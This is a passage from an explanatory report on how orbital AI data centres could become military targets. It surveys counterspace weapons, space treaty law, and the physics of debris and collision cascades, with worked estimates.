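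Officials also question whether they need so much computing in orbit. They are already paying for small processors on surveillance, communications and missile-warning satellites, and might buy a few satellites that process data for the others. One expert told Breaking Defense that "orders of magnitude" separate these needs from what the companies want to sell. O'Brien's remark is compatible with this, because a small processor beside the sensor is also computing in space. BCG advises governments to accept higher prices for defence uses that gain a strategic advantage from orbit, but the likely buyers have not yet agreed that they need orbital data centres.

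The research firm Quilty Space counted $541 million of investment in orbital data centres in the first three months of 2026, compared with $197 million in all of 2025. Nearly a third of the 2026 total came from one $170 million round for Starcloud, so the growth depends heavily on a few large deals. The investment also gives companies a reason to look for military customers, who might pay a premium that a commercial customer such as a bank would not.

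### How military customers would make the satellites targets

If a company announced that its satellites tracked missiles for Golden Dome, an enemy would need much less guesswork than Iran did when it chose Amazon's buildings in the Gulf. Such a satellite contributes directly to military action, and disabling it during a missile attack would give the enemy an obvious military advantage. The attacker would have a better legal argument than Iran had, but would still have to weigh the harm to civilians, including any from debris.

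Russia and China rely partly on nuclear missiles to deter the United States, and a shield that could stop those missiles would weaken the threat. In a war, either state would want to be able to disable the shield, and might need to do so for only the few minutes its missiles were in flight. This would also give them a stronger motive to attack the computers behind the shield than to attack most military servers, which an army can often do without for an hour.

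A shared network would spread this risk to civilian customers. Starmind's satellites would pass data to each other by laser, so SpaceX could presumably move a military task between them as easily as a cloud provider moves work between buildings. If the law treats each satellite as a separate object, like each hall on the campus in the earlier example, an attacker would need good evidence about the particular satellite it meant to hit. But destroying one satellite with about 90 chips would achieve almost nothing if the work moved to the next. To have a real effect, an attacker would have to disable many satellites at once, or the links between them, and would cut off hospitals and banks along with the army.

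The armed forces could avoid much of this by keeping their processors on their own satellites, which is roughly what officials told Breaking Defense they would prefer. An enemy would then have less reason to attack commercial data centres in orbit. Starmind would still be tied to a military system, because SpaceX plans to send Starmind's data to the ground through Starlink, which Ukraine's army already uses in the war with Russia. An attack on Starlink could cut Starmind's customers off from their data even if no army rented processors on Starmind.

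## The weapons that could reach a data centre in orbit

No attack on a data centre in orbit had been publicly reported by December 2026. Few such data centres existed, and the Lowy Institute treats the danger as a future one. However, armed forces already interfere with other satellites. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), which assesses 13 countries from public sources, found that only non-destructive methods were being used against satellites in current wars. Its information ends on 28 February, the day the war with Iran began.

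The US Defense Intelligence Agency published an assessment, *Challenges to Security in Space*, on 26 October 2026. It concentrates on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Space Warfare and New Worries* (David, 2026). In *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a military commentator likens Washington to a thief shouting "stop thief", because the United States is building space weapons too.

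Victoria Samson, who edits the Secure World Foundation's report, said on a panel at CSIS, an American think tank, that the US companies that track satellites are happy to discuss Russian and Chinese manoeuvres but not American ones (*What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, 2026). The public record therefore probably understates what the United States can do.

The DIA arranges the weapons on a scale from temporary jamming to permanent destruction.

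| Means | Who has used, tested or is developing it | Reversible? | Debris in orbit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and false signals | Most military powers; Russia, Ukraine and Iran have used it | Yes | No |
| Hacking | Both sides in the war in Ukraine | Usually | Only if it causes a collision or break-up |
| Attack on ground stations | Iran, reportedly, in 2026 | After repairs | No |
| Lasers and microwaves | China and Russia have lasers; China is studying microwaves | At low power | Few fragments, but a dead satellite is itself debris |
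| Satellites that approach others | China, Russia and the United States | Depends on what they do | From none to a great deal |
| Missiles from the ground | The United States, Russia, China and India | No | Yes |
| Nuclear explosion | Russia is developing a satellite to carry the weapon | No | Possibly thousands of dead satellites |

### Jamming, hacking and ground stations

A jammer drowns out a satellite's radio signal with noise. A related method, spoofing, transmits a false signal. In January 2026 Iran sent false GPS signals to Starlink terminals, which then could not determine their location and lost their connection. This largely cut Iranians off from Starlink until a fix came out, Samson told the panel, but it did not damage the satellites.

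Jamming an orbital data centre would likewise cut off its users in one area but leave its chips and data intact. A company training a model could collect the results later, but a missile-defence system would need its results immediately.

Hacking can do more lasting harm. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers attacked the ground terminals of the satellite company Viasat. Samson cited an analysis that counted 161 cyber incidents between 2022 and 2025, with both sides among the attackers. Some of the hackers were inexperienced. One Russian group called for attacks on ICEYE, which supplies Ukraine with radar images, but the group handed out information about the European Space Agency, to which ICEYE does not belong.

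An intruder who gained control of an orbital data centre could erase its data, as wiper malware did on Ukrainian government servers. The intruder might also switch off the cooling until the chips overheated beyond repair. Not all satellite operators take basic precautions. Secure World Foundation found that some communications satellites in high orbit send their data unencrypted.

An enemy can also attack the antennas on the ground, which are much easier to reach than a satellite. Clayton Swope of CSIS told the panel he thought Iran's targets in the Gulf had included a ground station belonging to the satellite operator SES, as well as the data centres. If so, the drones that hit Amazon could also have interrupted a data centre in space. The interruption would last until the operator repaired the station or sent its traffic through another.

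Operators with ground stations in many countries are harder to cut off. China reportedly sold Iran an imaging satellite and access to ground stations around the world, and Swope pointed out that someone with a laptop in a third country might have been controlling it. As with cloud computing, an attacker could then have to choose between leaving the service running and striking a neutral state.

### Lasers and microwaves

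Most known laser weapons target satellites' cameras. In 2018, Russia began deploying one, Peresvet, to five missile divisions to blind spy satellites while the missiles move, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites' sensors, and the fact sheet warns that by the mid-to-late 2020s it could have lasers strong enough to damage the satellites' structure. *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites* (Altman, 2026) reports the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment that China could put such weapons in orbit by the end of the decade. France and Germany have shown interest in lasers that interfere with satellites without destroying them.

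Dazzling a satellite's camera with a laser would do little to a data centre, because the chips can run without a camera. It might disturb the small cameras that many satellites use to steer by the stars, or the receivers for laser links. A stronger laser would be more dangerous because an orbital data centre has to expose large solar panels and radiators. If the laser pierced a cooling pipe, the chips would have to slow down or stop.

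High-power microwaves attack the electronics directly. A weak pulse may only make a computer restart, while a strong one can burn out its circuits. SpaceNews' *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* (2026) covers a March briefing in which Ron Lerch, who advises the Space Force's intelligence chief, described a recent Chinese research paper on a ground-based microwave weapon against satellites. Defense Daily's *Directed Energy Systems, Stealth Satellites Areas Of Concern In Chinese Roadmap* reports that Lerch said China's new five-year plan includes such weapons, and that Chinese papers describe them as a cheaper way than missiles to disable large networks. The plan and papers are evidence of intent, but they do not show that China has a weapon that works at 500 km.

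Either kind of beam can disable a satellite without breaking it apart. But a satellite that no longer responds to commands cannot avoid other objects, so disabling many of them would still leave large pieces of debris in busy orbits.

### Satellites that approach others

A satellite can threaten another by flying close to it and jamming it, grabbing it, firing something at it or ramming it. In 2022 the Chinese satellite SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way, into a higher orbit, and it could presumably tow a working one too. The Washington Times describes a fleet of Chinese robotic satellites that can capture and destroy others without creating debris. Robots for repairing orbital data centres would also arouse suspicion, because the arms they use to replace chips could break off another satellite's solar panels.

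Russia's behaviour looks more threatening. The U.S. Space Force lists probable prototypes of orbital weapons that Russia launched in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last four into orbits matching those of American national security satellites. One came within about 93 km of an American satellite, according to *DIA’s Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026), a summary of the DIA's findings on the website of the satellite company DeepSat. In May 2026 four Russian military satellites used a lot of fuel to line up with a commercial radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine. Swope identified the satellite as ICEYE's.

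He takes that alignment more seriously than closeness alone, because two satellites orbiting in the same plane can stay near each other with little fuel. Changing planes takes much more. At 500 or 600 km, a satellite moves at about 7.6 km a second, and turning its orbit by 10 degrees requires a change in velocity of about 1.3 km a second, more than most satellites carry fuel for. A single attacker could therefore reach one satellite after another in the same plane of a network, but would struggle to reach those in other planes unless it could wait months for the orbits to drift into line.

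The United States also has satellites that inspect others, and it practised close approaches with Britain and France in 2025. An American general called Chinese manoeuvres "dogfighting", but Samson objects to the word because it implies a hostile purpose that outsiders cannot see. The purpose is clearer when the satellite being approached belongs to a company helping the enemy. Russia told international regulators in 2025 that it regarded European satellites aiding Ukraine's army as "legitimate targets".

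### Missiles from the ground

The United States first tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1959 and the Soviet Union in 1963. China followed in 2007 and India in 2019. In Russia's latest test, in 2021, it used a Nudol missile to destroy one of its own old satellites at 470 km, just below the lowest orbits planned for Starmind. China may be able to reach much higher. It launched an object to 30,000 km in 2013, and the DIA thinks China probably intends to field weapons that can reach geosynchronous orbit, at 36,000 km.

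More states could build an anti-satellite missile than have tested one. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju explain that a missile can typically lift its payload to an altitude of about half its range. To reach Starmind's orbits, between 500 and 1,002 km, a state would therefore need a missile with a range of 1,000 to 2,000 km, which Iran has. The state would also need precise tracking and a warhead that can steer into a target moving at more than 7 km a second. The DIA's findings on Iran, as Karabashian lists them, include GPS jammers and a growing satellite programme but no such weapon.

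Missile-defence interceptors already have the steering needed to hit a satellite. Korda and Raju argue that hitting a satellite can be easier than hitting a missile, because a satellite follows a predictable path and carries no decoys, and the attacker can choose when to strike.

A hit is irreversible and scatters fragments that can threaten the attacker's own satellites. Samson thinks this has helped deter states from destroying satellites in war. The deterrent is weaker for a state with few satellites. According to the Space Force, Russian organisations operated 343 spacecraft at the end of 2025, compared with about 1,300 for China.

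### A nuclear explosion in orbit

The DIA reports that Russia is developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon. The weapon could cause "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" (quoted in David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Lerch estimated that detonating such a weapon could immediately affect at least a third of all satellites, which would be over 5,000 of the more than 15,000 active in orbit.

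A nuclear weapon exploded in space does most of its damage through radiation, because there is no air to carry a blast wave. X-rays strike every satellite in direct view of the explosion. The Earth's magnetic field then traps charged particles, and satellites that pass through them accumulate damage for months. This happened in 1962, when the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 km up. Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched the next day, failed within months. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns* (2026), an opinion article, warns that today's large satellite networks could fail in the same way.

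Orbital data centres might be especially vulnerable because many are to use chips designed for use on the ground. Suppose a satellite has enough shielding for five years of normal radiation, and the explosion raises the radiation level tenfold. If the satellite fails once it has absorbed its five-year dose, it will last six months. The tenfold increase is only an illustration, and the real one would depend on the weapon and the orbit, but every satellite in the affected region would age faster at the same time.

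There is little public evidence for the Russian project. Samson said in May that there had been almost no news of it for two years, except that a test satellite thought to be part of the programme was tumbling. President Putin said in 2024 that Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space. Neither the DIA nor Lerch, whose account is more cautious, reports that Russia has launched a weapon.

Samson considers its use very unlikely outside "an end of day situation", since it would wreck Russian and Chinese satellites along with American ones. Swope worries more, because Russia has less invested in space than its rivals. He co-wrote a 2024 article for CSIS on Russian weapons that could make parts of space unusable for up to a year. An operator that lost its satellites might have to delay launching replacements or shield them much more heavily. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space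 Force, has called the possible deployment of such a weapon "Day Zero", according to isstracker.pl's *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns*.

### Ten satellites out of 10,000

A large network seems to offer good protection against every other weapon. It would take 525 satellites of 120 kilowatts each to match the 63-megawatt design capacity of Yandex's Kaluga site. An enemy that shot down ten satellites in a network of 10,000 would remove only 0.1 per cent of the network's computing.

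Replacing ten lost satellites would add little to the operator's work. If each satellite lasts five years, a network of 10,000 needs 2,000 new ones a year to stay the same size, so ten satellites are less than two days' normal replacements.

Lerch similarly argued that it would be too expensive to use a "multimillion dollar" missile against one satellite in a network of 1,000. This argument is less convincing for data centres than for small communications satellites. BCG's cost estimate for orbit works out at about $20 million for each 120-kilowatt satellite, if the operator replaces it every five years. A $10 million missile would destroy something worth twice as much. But the attacker would still need 1,000 missiles, at a cost of $10 billion, to destroy a tenth of a 10,000-satellite network.

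The reassurance also depends on the network being large, and no such network was large in December 2026. If the 12 satellites of China's Three-Body constellation have equal capacity, losing one would remove about 8 per cent of the total. A military customer that relied on the first few satellites of any network would have far less protection than one using the full planned network.

### How one attack could affect many satellites

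The calculation assumes that an enemy has to attack the satellites one at a time. A nuclear explosion could disable many at once, and microwave weapons might make separate attacks cheap. Lerch said that a microwave weapon could fire "multiple times" until it had degraded a network as much as the attacker wanted. If one weapon could disable a satellite every ten minutes, ten weapons could disable 10,000 in a week, provided enough satellites passed within range. No state has publicly shown a weapon that can do this. Against such a weapon, adding satellites would protect the operator's network only briefly.

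Jamming can cut off a satellite network's users without damaging any satellite. Chinese researchers published papers in 2025 on using drones to jam satellite internet over a chosen area. Lerch said that users in the jammed area would get no data, however many satellites their provider had.

The satellites may also share a weakness. The bank's three zones in the earlier example protected it only while they failed independently, and 10,000 satellites that run the same software could fail together. An intruder who could get a harmful update into the operator's system might disable all of them overnight. The operator can reduce this risk by updating a few satellites first and waiting before it updates the rest, but it cannot wait long when the update fixes a flaw that hackers are already using. Starmind's satellites also all rely on Starlink to reach the ground, which is another shared weakness.

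Google's Suncatcher design has a different problem, because it packs 81 satellites into each tight cluster. If hitting one satellite disabled its whole cluster, ten hits would remove 8.1 per cent of a 10,000-satellite network instead of 0.1 per cent. An enemy satellite that got into the same orbit could threaten all 81 without changing its orbital plane. Google might protect a cluster by spacing the satellites farther apart, but that would slow the laser links between them.

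How well a large number of satellites protects the network therefore depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to blind a missile shield for ten minutes may only need to jam or hack the right links. Slowing a rival's AI for months would require lasting damage to a large part of the network, and shooting down satellites one at a time is a poor way to do that.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

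The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia, China and India have joined, forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. *How the U.S., Russia, and China Aim to Fight*, an article from Georgetown University, notes that the treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction. The term is usually understood to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not lasers, jammers or ordinary explosives.

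The treaty therefore allows Russia to develop its satellite, but not to put it in orbit with a nuclear weapon on board. Other states could find it hard to tell whether Russia had done so, because the treaty gives them no right to inspect satellites in orbit. A separate 1963 treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space. It binds Russia and the United States, but China never joined. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

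The Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit conventional weapons in orbit or missiles fired at satellites from the ground. It requires states to pay "due regard" to one another's interests and to consult before doing something that could cause harmful interference. It also applies international law, including the UN Charter, to space. An orbital data centre, like one on the ground, would have to be a military objective before an enemy could lawfully attack it. The Lowy Institute wants states to settle the wartime status of orbital data centres before companies launch them. It also wants states to set up crisis channels with cloud companies and satellite operators so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack, which is easy to do because a hacked satellite and a broken one can look the same from the ground.

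#### Pledges not to test

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. By 2024, 37 states had made the same pledge, including every member of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Of the four states that had carried out such tests, only the United States had made the pledge, while Russia, China and India had not. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling for the pledge. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

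The pledge is voluntary, and it does not stop a state from keeping the missiles, using them in war or testing a satellite that rams another. The Federation of American Scientists reports that at UN talks in July 2026 some states wanted a binding ban on destructive tests, while others objected that it would not cover developing or using the missiles, or weapons based in space. Missile defence is another obstacle, because a state with interceptors may fear that limits on anti-satellite missiles will also restrict its interceptors. Korda and Raju argue that states could give up tests that create debris without giving up missile defence, because such tests have little military value.

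Golden Dome may soon show how much the American pledge covers. By May the United States had awarded 12 contracts for interceptors based in orbit. Samson notes that these interceptors could "point up as well as point down", and so attack satellites as well as missiles. Swope expects that testing one above the atmosphere would create debris, and that Washington would say the pledge did not apply because the weapon was fired from orbit, not from the ground. Samson thinks such a test would respect the letter of the pledge but not its spirit. The UN talks are due to run until 2028, when, as Samson understands it, the United States hopes to have its first interceptors working.

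## What the debris from an attack in orbit would do

Experts in Bloomberg's October 2026 report warned that debris from attacks on orbital data centres could make important parts of space unusable. The Lowy Institute describes the danger more mildly, listing weather forecasting, navigation and disaster relief among the services that could suffer.

An orbit becomes unusable in practice when operators lose satellites to debris faster than they can afford to replace them. Debris never blocks an orbit completely, because even a badly littered one is almost entirely empty. How close an attack would come to making an orbit unusable depends on how many fragments it made, how long they stayed up and how often they hit other objects.

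### Why small fragments destroy satellites

Most fragments cross a satellite's path at an angle, rather than drifting slowly past it in the same orbit. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) averages over all possible angles and finds a typical collision speed of four thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 km a second.

At that speed, an aluminium ball 1 cm across, which weighs 1.4 grams, has as much energy as a one-tonne car travelling at 43 km an hour. All of that energy hits a spot a few centimetres wide. If the ball hits a computer or a fuel tank, it can end the satellite's working life. If it hits a solar panel, it may only make a hole and reduce the satellite's power slightly.

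Breaking a whole satellite apart takes a heavier fragment. In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, Lewis and Kessler use the rule that a fragment moving at 10 km a second can shatter a satellite up to 1,250 times its own mass, so 0.8 kg is enough for a one-tonne satellite. In a ground test, American researchers fired a 570-gram projectile at 6.8 km a second into DebriSat, a 56 kg model of a modern satellite. The model broke into more than 200,000 pieces over 2 mm long.

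Small fragments can disable a satellite, but usually only large ones break it up into more debris. Ground radar can usually track objects in low orbit only if they are at least about 10 cm across, so operators can steer satellites around the large fragments but cannot see most of the small ones coming.

### How long debris stays up

The thin air several hundred kilometres up gradually slows debris until it falls and burns. The air is roughly 25 times thinner at 600 km than at 400 km, and roughly 250 times thinner at 800 km than at 400 km. Debris that would fall within months at one altitude can therefore stay in orbit for centuries a few hundred kilometres higher.

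| Altitude | Rough time before debris falls | Planned data centres at or near this altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 400 km | Weeks to about a year | None of the large networks |
| 600 km | A few years to a few decades | Suncatcher, Starmind, Project Sunrise |
| 800 km | Decades to centuries | Starmind, Project Sunrise |

The ranges are wide because fragments and solar activity both vary. A flake of insulation experiences much more drag for its weight than a steel bolt, so it comes down sooner. When the Sun is active, it heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which increases drag and brings debris down faster.

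Real break-ups fit this pattern. In 1985 the United States destroyed a satellite at 525 km, and all 285 fragments in the public catalogue had fallen within about 15 years. Lewis and Kessler also studied two break-ups at 780 and 860 km, and found that a significant proportion of the fragments will stay in orbit for decades or centuries.

### What past missile tests left behind

Missile tests are the best evidence of what an attack on an orbital data centre would do. These tests have produced far more debris than accidents usually do, according to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial*.

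| Test | Altitude | Mass of satellite | Tracked fragments | Still in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | 525 km | 850 kg | 285 | None |
| China, 2007 | 860 km | 750 kg | About 3,500 | Most |
| India, 2019 | 274 km | 740 kg | About 130 | None |
| Russia, 2021 | About 485 km | 1,750 kg | About 1,800 | Few |

Russia's satellite was more than twice as heavy as China's, but China's test did much more lasting harm because it took place at a higher altitude. When Thiele and colleagues mapped low Earth orbit in June 2025, tracked debris was densest at about 800 km. Much of it still came from the Chinese test and from a 2009 accidental collision at 780 km between Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and a dead Russian one.

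The Russian debris was dangerous at first. *Combat in orbit* reports that there were 1,800 fragments and that astronauts on the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their escape craft. But the fragments were low enough for air drag to bring most of them down within a few years.

An attack on a Starmind satellite at 500 km would probably have similar effects. SpaceX's licence also covers orbits up to 1,002 km, well above the orbit of the satellite that China destroyed. Debris there would stay in orbit for longer than the company's plans cover, and very likely for longer than the war lasted.

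### How many fragments one satellite makes

NASA's standard breakup model estimates the number of fragments from a collision violent enough to shatter a satellite:

number of fragments longer than L metres = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^−1.71

M is the combined mass in kilograms of the objects that collide. For 1,000 kg, the formula gives about 900 pieces over 10 cm and 47,000 over 1 cm. Operators can track and avoid only the pieces over 10 cm, which are about 2 per cent of those over 1 cm. The number of pieces is multiplied by about 51 each time the minimum size falls tenfold, so there would also be some 2.4 million pieces over 1 mm, which can damage solar cells.

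The number of pieces grows more slowly than the satellite's mass. Breaking up one of SpaceX's AI1 satellites, which weigh about 2.4 tonnes each, would produce about 1,800 pieces larger than 10 cm and about 90,000 larger than 1 cm.

Judging by past tests, the formula's estimate for a satellite that nobody has built could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The satellite that China destroyed and the interceptor that hit it weighed about 1,350 kg together. For that mass the formula gives about 1,100 pieces over 10 cm, but the catalogue lists three times as many. For Russia's test it gives about 1,400, counting only the satellite's mass, which is fairly close to the 1,800 reported. For the American test of 1985 it gives about 800, nearly three times too many. For DebriSat it gives 85,000 pieces over 2 mm, but there were more than 200,000.

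### How often the fragments would hit something

A satellite sweeps through a certain volume of space each year, and the number of hits depends on how many fragments that volume contains:

hits = density of fragments × speed × exposed area × time

If the 47,000 pieces over 1 cm were spread evenly between 450 and 750 km above the Earth, they would occupy a shell of about 183 billion cubic kilometres, with one piece for every 3.9 million cubic kilometres. An AI1 satellite, with its solar panels and radiator, might expose about 500 square metres. At 10 km a second, it would sweep out about 158,000 cubic kilometres a year and be hit about once every 25 years. A network of 10,000 satellites would be hit about once a day.

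Most of these hits would be on thin panels. If the body, which holds the chips and fuel, makes up a tenth of the exposed area, a fragment would hit the body of any one satellite about once in 250 years. The effect of a hit on the radiator is harder to predict, because a hole between two cooling pipes may do little damage, while a hole in a pipe could stop the chips.

Larger structures would be hit more often. The largest solar array that Breaking Defense mentions, at 16 square kilometres, would take about 1,300 hits a year from the debris of a single one-tonne satellite.

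Destroying more satellites multiplies the debris hits on the survivors. The table assumes that each destroyed satellite weighs one tonne, that the survivors would otherwise work for five years, and that a hit on a survivor's body always disables it.

| Satellites destroyed | Hits on each survivor per year | Hits on its body per year | Average working life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 | Almost 5 years |
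| 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 4.5 years |
| 100 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4 | 3 months |

After ten break-ups, an operator would have to launch about 10 per cent more satellites than planned to keep its network the same size. After a hundred, it would have to launch more than twice as many as planned. Few companies would pay for that, especially when computing in orbit is already likely to cost more than on the ground. So by the practical definition, the shell would become unusable for data centres after between ten and a few hundred break-ups.

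Debris also lets missiles damage a large network beyond the satellites they hit. If an attacker shot down 100 satellites out of 10,000, the fragments could cut the working life of the other 9,900 by more than half. The full effect would take years, and the debris would affect the attacker's own satellites in the same orbital shell equally.

#### What the estimate leaves out

Fragments from a break-up travel at first in a compact cloud. Lewis and Kessler modelled four real break-ups and found that the fragments were still densest near the altitude of the break-up six months later. After an attack at 600 km, a satellite at that altitude would therefore take more hits than average, and one at 740 km would take fewer.

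Two of the other simplifications make the estimate too high. The table assumes that a flat panel always faces the oncoming fragments, but a panel turning at random would expose only half its area on average. It also assumes that no debris falls for five years, although many of the lighter pieces at 600 km would come down in that time. But the estimate leaves out pieces smaller than 1 cm and all the debris already in orbit. The true number of hits could be several times higher or lower, but that would not change the contrast between one break-up and a thousand.

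### Kessler syndrome

The calculation so far leaves out new debris from the surviving satellites. A fragment that shatters one of them creates another cloud of debris, which can shatter more satellites. This chain reaction is known as Kessler syndrome, after Donald Kessler, a former NASA scientist who described it with Burton Cour-Palais in 1978.

The chain of collisions dies out if each break-up shatters, on average, fewer than one further satellite before its fragments fall. If the average is above one, each round of collisions is larger than the last, as in an epidemic.

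Lewis and Kessler estimate that a shattered satellite typically leaves about 112 fragments heavy enough to shatter another of the same mass. Suppose these fragments spread through the same shell among 10,000 satellites, each with a solid body of 50 square metres, and no satellite steers out of the way. The fragments would shatter about one satellite every ten years. If the fragments fell after eight years, each break-up would cause 0.8 more on average, and the chain would slowly die out. In a similar but higher shell, around 800 km, the fragments might stay for 80 years, and each break-up would cause about eight more. With 100,000 satellites, each break-up would cause eight more even at the lower altitude.

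Lewis and Kessler do this calculation using data from real break-ups and compare the results with the satellites and rocket stages now in orbit. They define two thresholds. Above the lower one, debris increases until it settles at a higher level. Above the upper one, the runaway threshold, debris never stops increasing as long as operators keep the number of intact objects the same. In 1999, the only altitudes below 1,020 km that were above the runaway threshold were those between 800 and 970 km. By March 2025, nearly every altitude from 520 to 1,000 km was above it, which covers almost all the orbits in Starmind's licence.

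"Runaway" describes where the trend leads over an unlimited time, not how fast it gets there. Thiele and colleagues write that such a cascade takes decades to centuries to develop. An attack would speed it up by adding many fragments at once, but it would not surround the Earth with debris within hours, as happens in films.

The original model also doesn't account for operators who steer their satellites around debris and remove old ones. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) adjusts the model for both practices and calculates how large each network could grow before its orbits became unstable. The paper argues that operators should stay below these sizes, and notes that companies have announced plans for more than 1.8 million satellites. Starmind accounts for a million of them. Some experts, who were not assuming an attack, told Engadget that data centres on that scale would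 do devastating harm to low Earth orbit (*Orbital AI data centers could work, but they might ruin Earth*).

The critical sizes also depend on operators keeping control of their satellites. If an attack disabled many satellites at once, they could neither steer nor leave their orbits, so a network that had been below its critical size might then be above it.

### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues have tried to measure how much low Earth orbit depends on satellites steering to avoid collisions. Their CRASH Clock gives the expected time until two tracked objects might collide if every satellite suddenly stopped manoeuvring. They count the objects at each altitude and apply almost the same formula as above, but with satellites as both the targets and the objects that hit them.

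They illustrate this with the busiest part of Starlink's orbit, at an altitude of around 550 km. The shell they consider holds about 3,600 satellites, each circling the Earth every hour and a half. If none of them steered, two would pass within 10 metres of each other about every 11 days, even though there is on average only one satellite for every 5 million cubic kilometres there.

Any satellite can pass close to any other, so doubling their number quadruples the rate of close passes. This is why the CRASH Clock has fallen so quickly since SpaceX and others began launching very large networks. The values below come from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page and from Thiele and colleagues.

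| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2020 | 102 days | 1% |
| January 2022 | 26 days | 4% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

If low Earth orbit held ten times as many satellites, with the same sizes and the same spread of altitudes, the Clock would fall a hundredfold, from 2.5 days to 36 minutes. The planned networks would use more altitudes than today's satellites do, which would make the drop smaller, but their satellites would also be larger, which would make it greater.

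The Clock's value of 2.5 days for May 2026 means that there is a serious risk of a collision within that time, not that one is certain. The Clock counts any two satellites that pass within 10 metres as a possible collision, though many such pairs would miss. Thiele and colleagues chose this distance because a satellite with long panels can hit another even when their centres are several metres apart. When they used 4.8 metres instead, the value for June 2025 rose from 5.5 to 23 days. At the same ratio, the value for May 2026 would be about ten days. The trend is the same at either distance.

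The Clock does not measure Kessler syndrome either. The paper on the Clock compares a major collision with the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, because the damage would be severe and lasting but satellites would keep operating despite it, at higher risk.

They checked their formula by simulating the actual orbits of all tracked objects, and the two methods agreed to within a factor of two. SpaceX's own records are consistent with the result. Starlink satellites made 148,696 manoeuvres to avoid collisions between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. Most of these probably weren't needed to prevent a collision, since operators move a satellite while the risk is still small, but keeping the orbit safe still takes constant work.

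This work can fail without an attack. During a solar storm in May 2024, the upper atmosphere swelled and nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit had to manoeuvre within three days, making their positions very hard to predict. In 2019 a European satellite had to move out of the way of a Starlink satellite because a fault in SpaceX's alert system had left the company unaware of the danger.

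### When an orbit becomes unusable

The debris of one satellite destroyed by a missile would slightly shorten the average life of the others in its shell, but it would not make the shell unusable. At 500 km, most of the debris would be gone within about 15 years. It would add about 900 objects to the more than 25,000 that, according to Forethought, were tracked in low Earth orbit in 2024. Operators could steer satellites around these 900 objects, which are also the pieces most likely to start a chain reaction of collisions.

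People could still leave Earth through the debris. A rocket with 50 square metres exposed, taking five minutes to cross the shell of debris, would have about a one in 26 million chance of hitting a fragment from one broken satellite. After a thousand break-ups, the chance would be about one in 26,000. The debris would mainly endanger satellites that stay in the shell for years, though a satellite climbing slowly through it to a higher orbit would also be at risk for longer than the rocket.

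Many attacks, such as jamming and hacking, would create no debris. An enemy that wanted to interrupt an orbital data centre for a day would have little reason to blow it up.

However, operators cannot steer around the 98 per cent of fragments over 1 cm that are too small to track. If an enemy destroyed 100 satellites, the tracked debris would also more than quadruple the number of objects to avoid. MIT AeroAstro's *ARCLab for Space.com* reports that the share of satellites making more than ten avoidance manoeuvres a month rose from 0.2 per cent in 2019 to 1.4 per cent by early 2025. Each manoeuvre uses fuel and temporarily makes the satellite's position harder to predict. One study that Thiele and colleagues cite found errors of up to 40 km immediately afterwards.

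#### Higher orbits and tight formations

The warning is most convincing for orbits above about 700 km. A year-long war could leave debris there for a century, and most of the people harmed would have had no part in the war. The Lowy Institute wants stronger rules to hold those who cause debris accountable. Such rules might discourage tests in peacetime but would be hard to enforce against a state in the middle of a major war.

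Suncatcher's planned orbit, at about 650 km, lies between the two cases. Mojtaba Akhavan-Tafti, a space scientist, writes in SpaceWar that this is one of the most congested parts of low Earth orbit, and that in the worst case a cascade of collisions could leave some orbital bands "effectively unusable for decades".

Google also plans to fly its satellites less than 200 metres apart. If one of them broke into 47,000 pieces over 1 cm that flew off equally in all directions, about nine would hit a satellite 200 metres away with 100 square metres facing the breakup. They would hit it at perhaps 100 metres a second, far slower than ordinary debris, so they might crack its panels without destroying it. But every fragment's new orbit would pass through the place where the first satellite broke up, and the surviving satellites would keep returning to the same region. Google would have little room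 to steer them without breaking the formation their laser links need.

#### Attacks on a whole region

Intelligence agencies of NATO countries suspect that Russia is developing a weapon that would release clouds of pellets to hit many Starlink satellites at once, according to PBS's *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service*. Brigadier General Christopher Horner, a Canadian space commander, said such an attack would "blanket an entire orbital regime" and hit every other satellite in similar orbits. If other companies' satellites flew among Starmind's, Russia could not use the weapon on Starmind's alone. The weapon may not exist, and Russia might be unwilling to accept the damage to its own satellites.

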